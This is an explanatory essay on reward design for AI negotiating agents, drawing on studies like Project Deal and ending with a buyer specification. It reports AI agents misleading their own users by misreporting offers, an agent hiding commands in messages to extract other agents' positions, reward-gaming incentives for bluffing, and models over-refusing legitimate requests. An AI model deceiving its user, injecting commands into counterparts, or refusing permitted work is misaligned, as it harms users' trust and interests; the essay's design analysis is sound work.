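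These feelings predict later results. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated twice. Those with higher subjective value after the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after controlling for first-round earnings. They were also more willing to negotiate with the same person again, which first-round earnings did not predict. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015) found that earlier profitable or unprofitable dealings shifted people's feelings, motives and opening positions in a later negotiation.

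The two-round result is an association, so part of it may reflect easygoing people who both enjoy negotiating and do well at it. The participants were also dealing with other people, and a seller annoyed by a program may or may not blame its user.

Suppose a hard bargain saves the user $g$ dollars but lowers the chance of a future deal by $\Delta$, and that deal would be worth $v$ dollars. The hard bargain pays only if

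$$g > \Delta v.$$

If the negotiator saves the user 10 dollars but cuts the chance of a later deal worth 40 dollars from 60% to 30%, the user loses an expected 12 dollars on the later deal. A reward computed from a single negotiation counts only the 10 dollars saved. For a one-off purchase from a stranger, the value of later deals, $v$, is close to zero, so any consideration for the seller has to come from the user's wishes or from ethics.

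Satisfaction can't replace money in the reward, however. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* notes that some influences improve economic results but lower satisfaction, or the reverse. Users can also fail to notice a poor result. In Project Deal, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were large, since the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. An agent trained to please its user could learn to be charming while getting the user worse prices.

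### The user's own limits and preferences

Project Deal also shows what an agent can miss about its own user. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the agents then bargained without consulting anyone. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A reward for low prices could have scored that purchase highly.

Asking the user more questions helps. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a conversation before the negotiation raised earnings by 7.0%, about half the gain from having the user available throughout.

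But a user's approval protects them only if they can see the real offer. Agents also misled their own simulated users in 14.3% of negotiations, mostly by misreporting what the other side had offered or leaving out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept because the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The rate of misleading users ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

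### Where each requirement belongs

Designers can put a requirement into the reward as an extra term, enforce it as a hard constraint, build it into the training partner, or describe it in words for another model to judge.

A reward term sets a price on misconduct, and the agent may find the price worth paying. If a lie gains $g$ dollars, a checking program catches it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $k$, then lying pays whenever

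$$g > qk.$$

If a checker catches a quarter of lies, the penalty has to exceed 40 dollars to deter a bluff that gains the agent 10 dollars. A large penalty also means the agent loses more when the checker flags a true statement as a lie, which could teach the agent to avoid saying anything useful.

Combining reward terms doesn't always combine their benefits. Li and Shi trained a small language model with one reward setting that reduced harmful behaviour overall and another that reduced leaks of private information. Merging the two settings worked no better than using either alone.

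A hard constraint works best where software can detect every breach. The language-model buyer trained on Amazon listings learned from a penalty to stay within its budget, but a program that blocks any offer above the budget is safer. Software can also check a claim like "this is my maximum" against the real maximum, but it can't easily check whether a bicycle's gears slip.

Anthropic argues that rules make behaviour more predictable and testable but can apply badly to situations nobody foresaw. A filter that blocked every figure above a 200-dollar budget would also block the harmless remark that a new bicycle costs 400 dollars.

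Telling an agent to be wary can also make it too cautious. Three of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested failed more than half the time, mainly by refusing legitimate requests. When the researchers told models to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger, the failure rate of GPT-5-mini, one of those three, rose from 44% to 76%.

A realistic training partner teaches the agent what people will accept. If the same partner returns and remembers earlier negotiations, it can also teach the value of goodwill. But the agent learns only from how its negotiations turn out. If real sellers can't detect a bluff, a realistic simulated seller won't either, and the agent will learn that bluffing works. More realistic partners can therefore reduce lost deals without making the agent honest.

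### Describing the style in words

Some requirements resist formulas. Few users could write an equation for a polite or versatile negotiator, but most could recognise one. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon and colleagues let users define a style by example and had a language model, GPT-3, apply it. Training on Deal or No Deal went as follows:

1. The user supplies three sample negotiations. Each comes with a yes or no answer to whether the agent showed the desired style, and a short explanation.
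2. The agent negotiates with a fixed partner trained on human dialogues. They exchange dialogue acts instead of sentences.
3. A program gives GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's examples and the new negotiation, then asks whether the agent showed the style.
4. "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. The agent learns from this number by policy gradient.

GPT-3 doesn't change during training. Kwon and colleagues checked its outputs using four negotiating styles whose exact definitions they didn't give it. A versatile agent never repeats a proposal, a stubborn agent keeps repeating one, a competitive agent scores more than its partner, and a push-over scores less.

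Averaged over the four styles, GPT-3's judgments matched the definitions 90% of the time, while those of a small network trained on the same three examples matched 50% of the time. Agents trained on GPT-3's judgments then showed the right style in 80% of negotiations, compared with 84% for agents trained on the exact definitions and 33% for agents trained on the small network's judgments.

| Style | Agent's points minus partner's | Agreement |
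|---|---|---|
| Versatile | +0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 100% |
| Competitive | +2.92 | 88% |
| Stubborn | +1.36 | 82% |

The user's examples clearly changed how the agents bargained. The competitive and stubborn agents lost more deals, even though the partner was a program.

In the pilot study mentioned earlier, each of the ten users labelled three negotiations for the style they had chosen. The researchers trained one agent on each user's labels and another on the same labels reversed. Users then rated how well each agent matched their chosen style in ten test negotiations. The agents trained on the original labels averaged 3.72 out of 5, and those trained on the reversed labels averaged 1.56. The method evidently picked up what users meant, but an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat. The study didn't test an agent that was simply given instructions, and users read the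 negotiations instead of taking part.

GPT-3's judgments depended on how the user explained the examples. Its accuracy for the stubborn style was 97% with the original examples. Replacing "stubborn" with a synonym lowered it to 91%, and changing the explanations lowered it to 79%.

GPT-3 could also misunderstand a concept. In a separate test on simple two-player games, with no examples, it gave only a partly correct definition of Rawlsian fairness, which means making the worse-off player's reward as large as possible. Its accuracy on most concepts fell when the researchers rearranged the payoffs of familiar games. GPT-3 is several generations old, so current models would probably make fewer of these errors.

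A better model wouldn't fix an incomplete description. In one sample game, the agent trained to be stubborn asked for the hat and one ball five times, and the talks ended with neither side scoring. That dialogue fits the definition of stubborn, which doesn't mention reaching a deal. It is therefore safer to reward the agent for both its style and the user's gain than for its style alone.

### What instructions alone can do

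Designers can also tell a language model how to bargain in its prompt. Unlike training, prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so results from prompted agents don't show what a reward for the same behaviour would produce. They do give some idea of how different bargaining styles work.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other, and a language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

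Warm agents closed more deals and left the other side more satisfied, but earned less per deal. In negotiations over several issues, the extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents earned more per deal but created less joint value. People chose their agents' instructions, so warm and cold agents may have differed in other ways.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages to trick other agents into revealing their positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition for the other side's satisfaction. Another agent, instructed to prepare thoroughly before bargaining, ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction, so a good result for the user doesn't require an unhappy counterpart. Language models gave these satisfaction ratings, though their ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with people's.

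Project Deal found much weaker effects. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. But this was a small market among colleagues, and every agent was a Claude model.

Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies did affect results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also cites that study as evidence that results still vary substantially depending on who delegates. A designer therefore can't assume that an instruction to be fair or tough will change the outcome.

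### A specification for a used-goods buyer

The following design draws on the evidence above, though nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a user wants to buy a used bicycle and would be happy to pay 150 dollars. A shop sells an equally good one for 180.

**Reward.** For a deal at price $P$, the agent earns

$$r = 180 - \max(P,\ 150).$$

This is the user's saving compared with the shop's price, except that the agent gets no extra reward for pushing the price below 150. The table shows the effect on three policies, using made-up probabilities of a deal.

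| Policy | Chance of a deal | Average saving | Average reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out for $120 | 30% | $18 | 9 |
| Hold out for $150 | 50% | $15 | 15 |
| Settle at $160 | 85% | $17 | 17 |

The cap makes it best for the agent to settle at 160 dollars instead of holding out for 120 and losing most of its deals. This costs the user a dollar of average savings but treats the seller better. The cap also works without knowing the seller's lowest price. Adding part of the seller's score to the agent's reward wouldn't have the same effect in a negotiation over price alone. The user sets the cap and can remove it to maximize savings.

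The agent earns a reward of 0 if it fails to reach a deal, because the user can still go to the shop. A penalty for failing could lead the agent to pay more than the shop charges, as in the television example.

Software blocks any offer above 180 dollars, because it can check this limit perfectly. It also blocks promises about anything except the price and collection of the bicycle. The agent may decline to reveal its limit but must not state a false one, and it may mention other offers only if the user has confirmed them. A separate checker reviews these claims before the agent sends them. The user approves the final deal after seeing the seller's actual message, because the agent's summary may be wrong.

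The agent practises with several simulated sellers whose willingness to accept offers matches records of what people accepted and refused. Some leave when the agent repeats a demand, so insisting risks losing the deal, as it would with a person. Others won't sell below 180 dollars, so the agent learns when to walk away. Some press it to reveal its limit. If the user expects to deal with the same people again, the sellers should return for later rounds and remember how the agent treated them.

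To test the agent, people selling for real money should bargain with it and with the same model before training. The main measure is the average saving over all negotiations, including those that end without a deal. Testers should report agreement rates separately for cases where a worthwhile deal was possible and cases where it wasn't, since closing a deal is a mistake when no worthwhile one exists.

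They also need to read the transcripts and compare the agent's claims with its private information. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that negotiators can behave very differently yet produce similar total surplus. Finally, sellers should complete the Subjective Value Inventory and report whether they would deal with the user again. This should include sellers whose talks failed, because the agent is most likely to have annoyed them.
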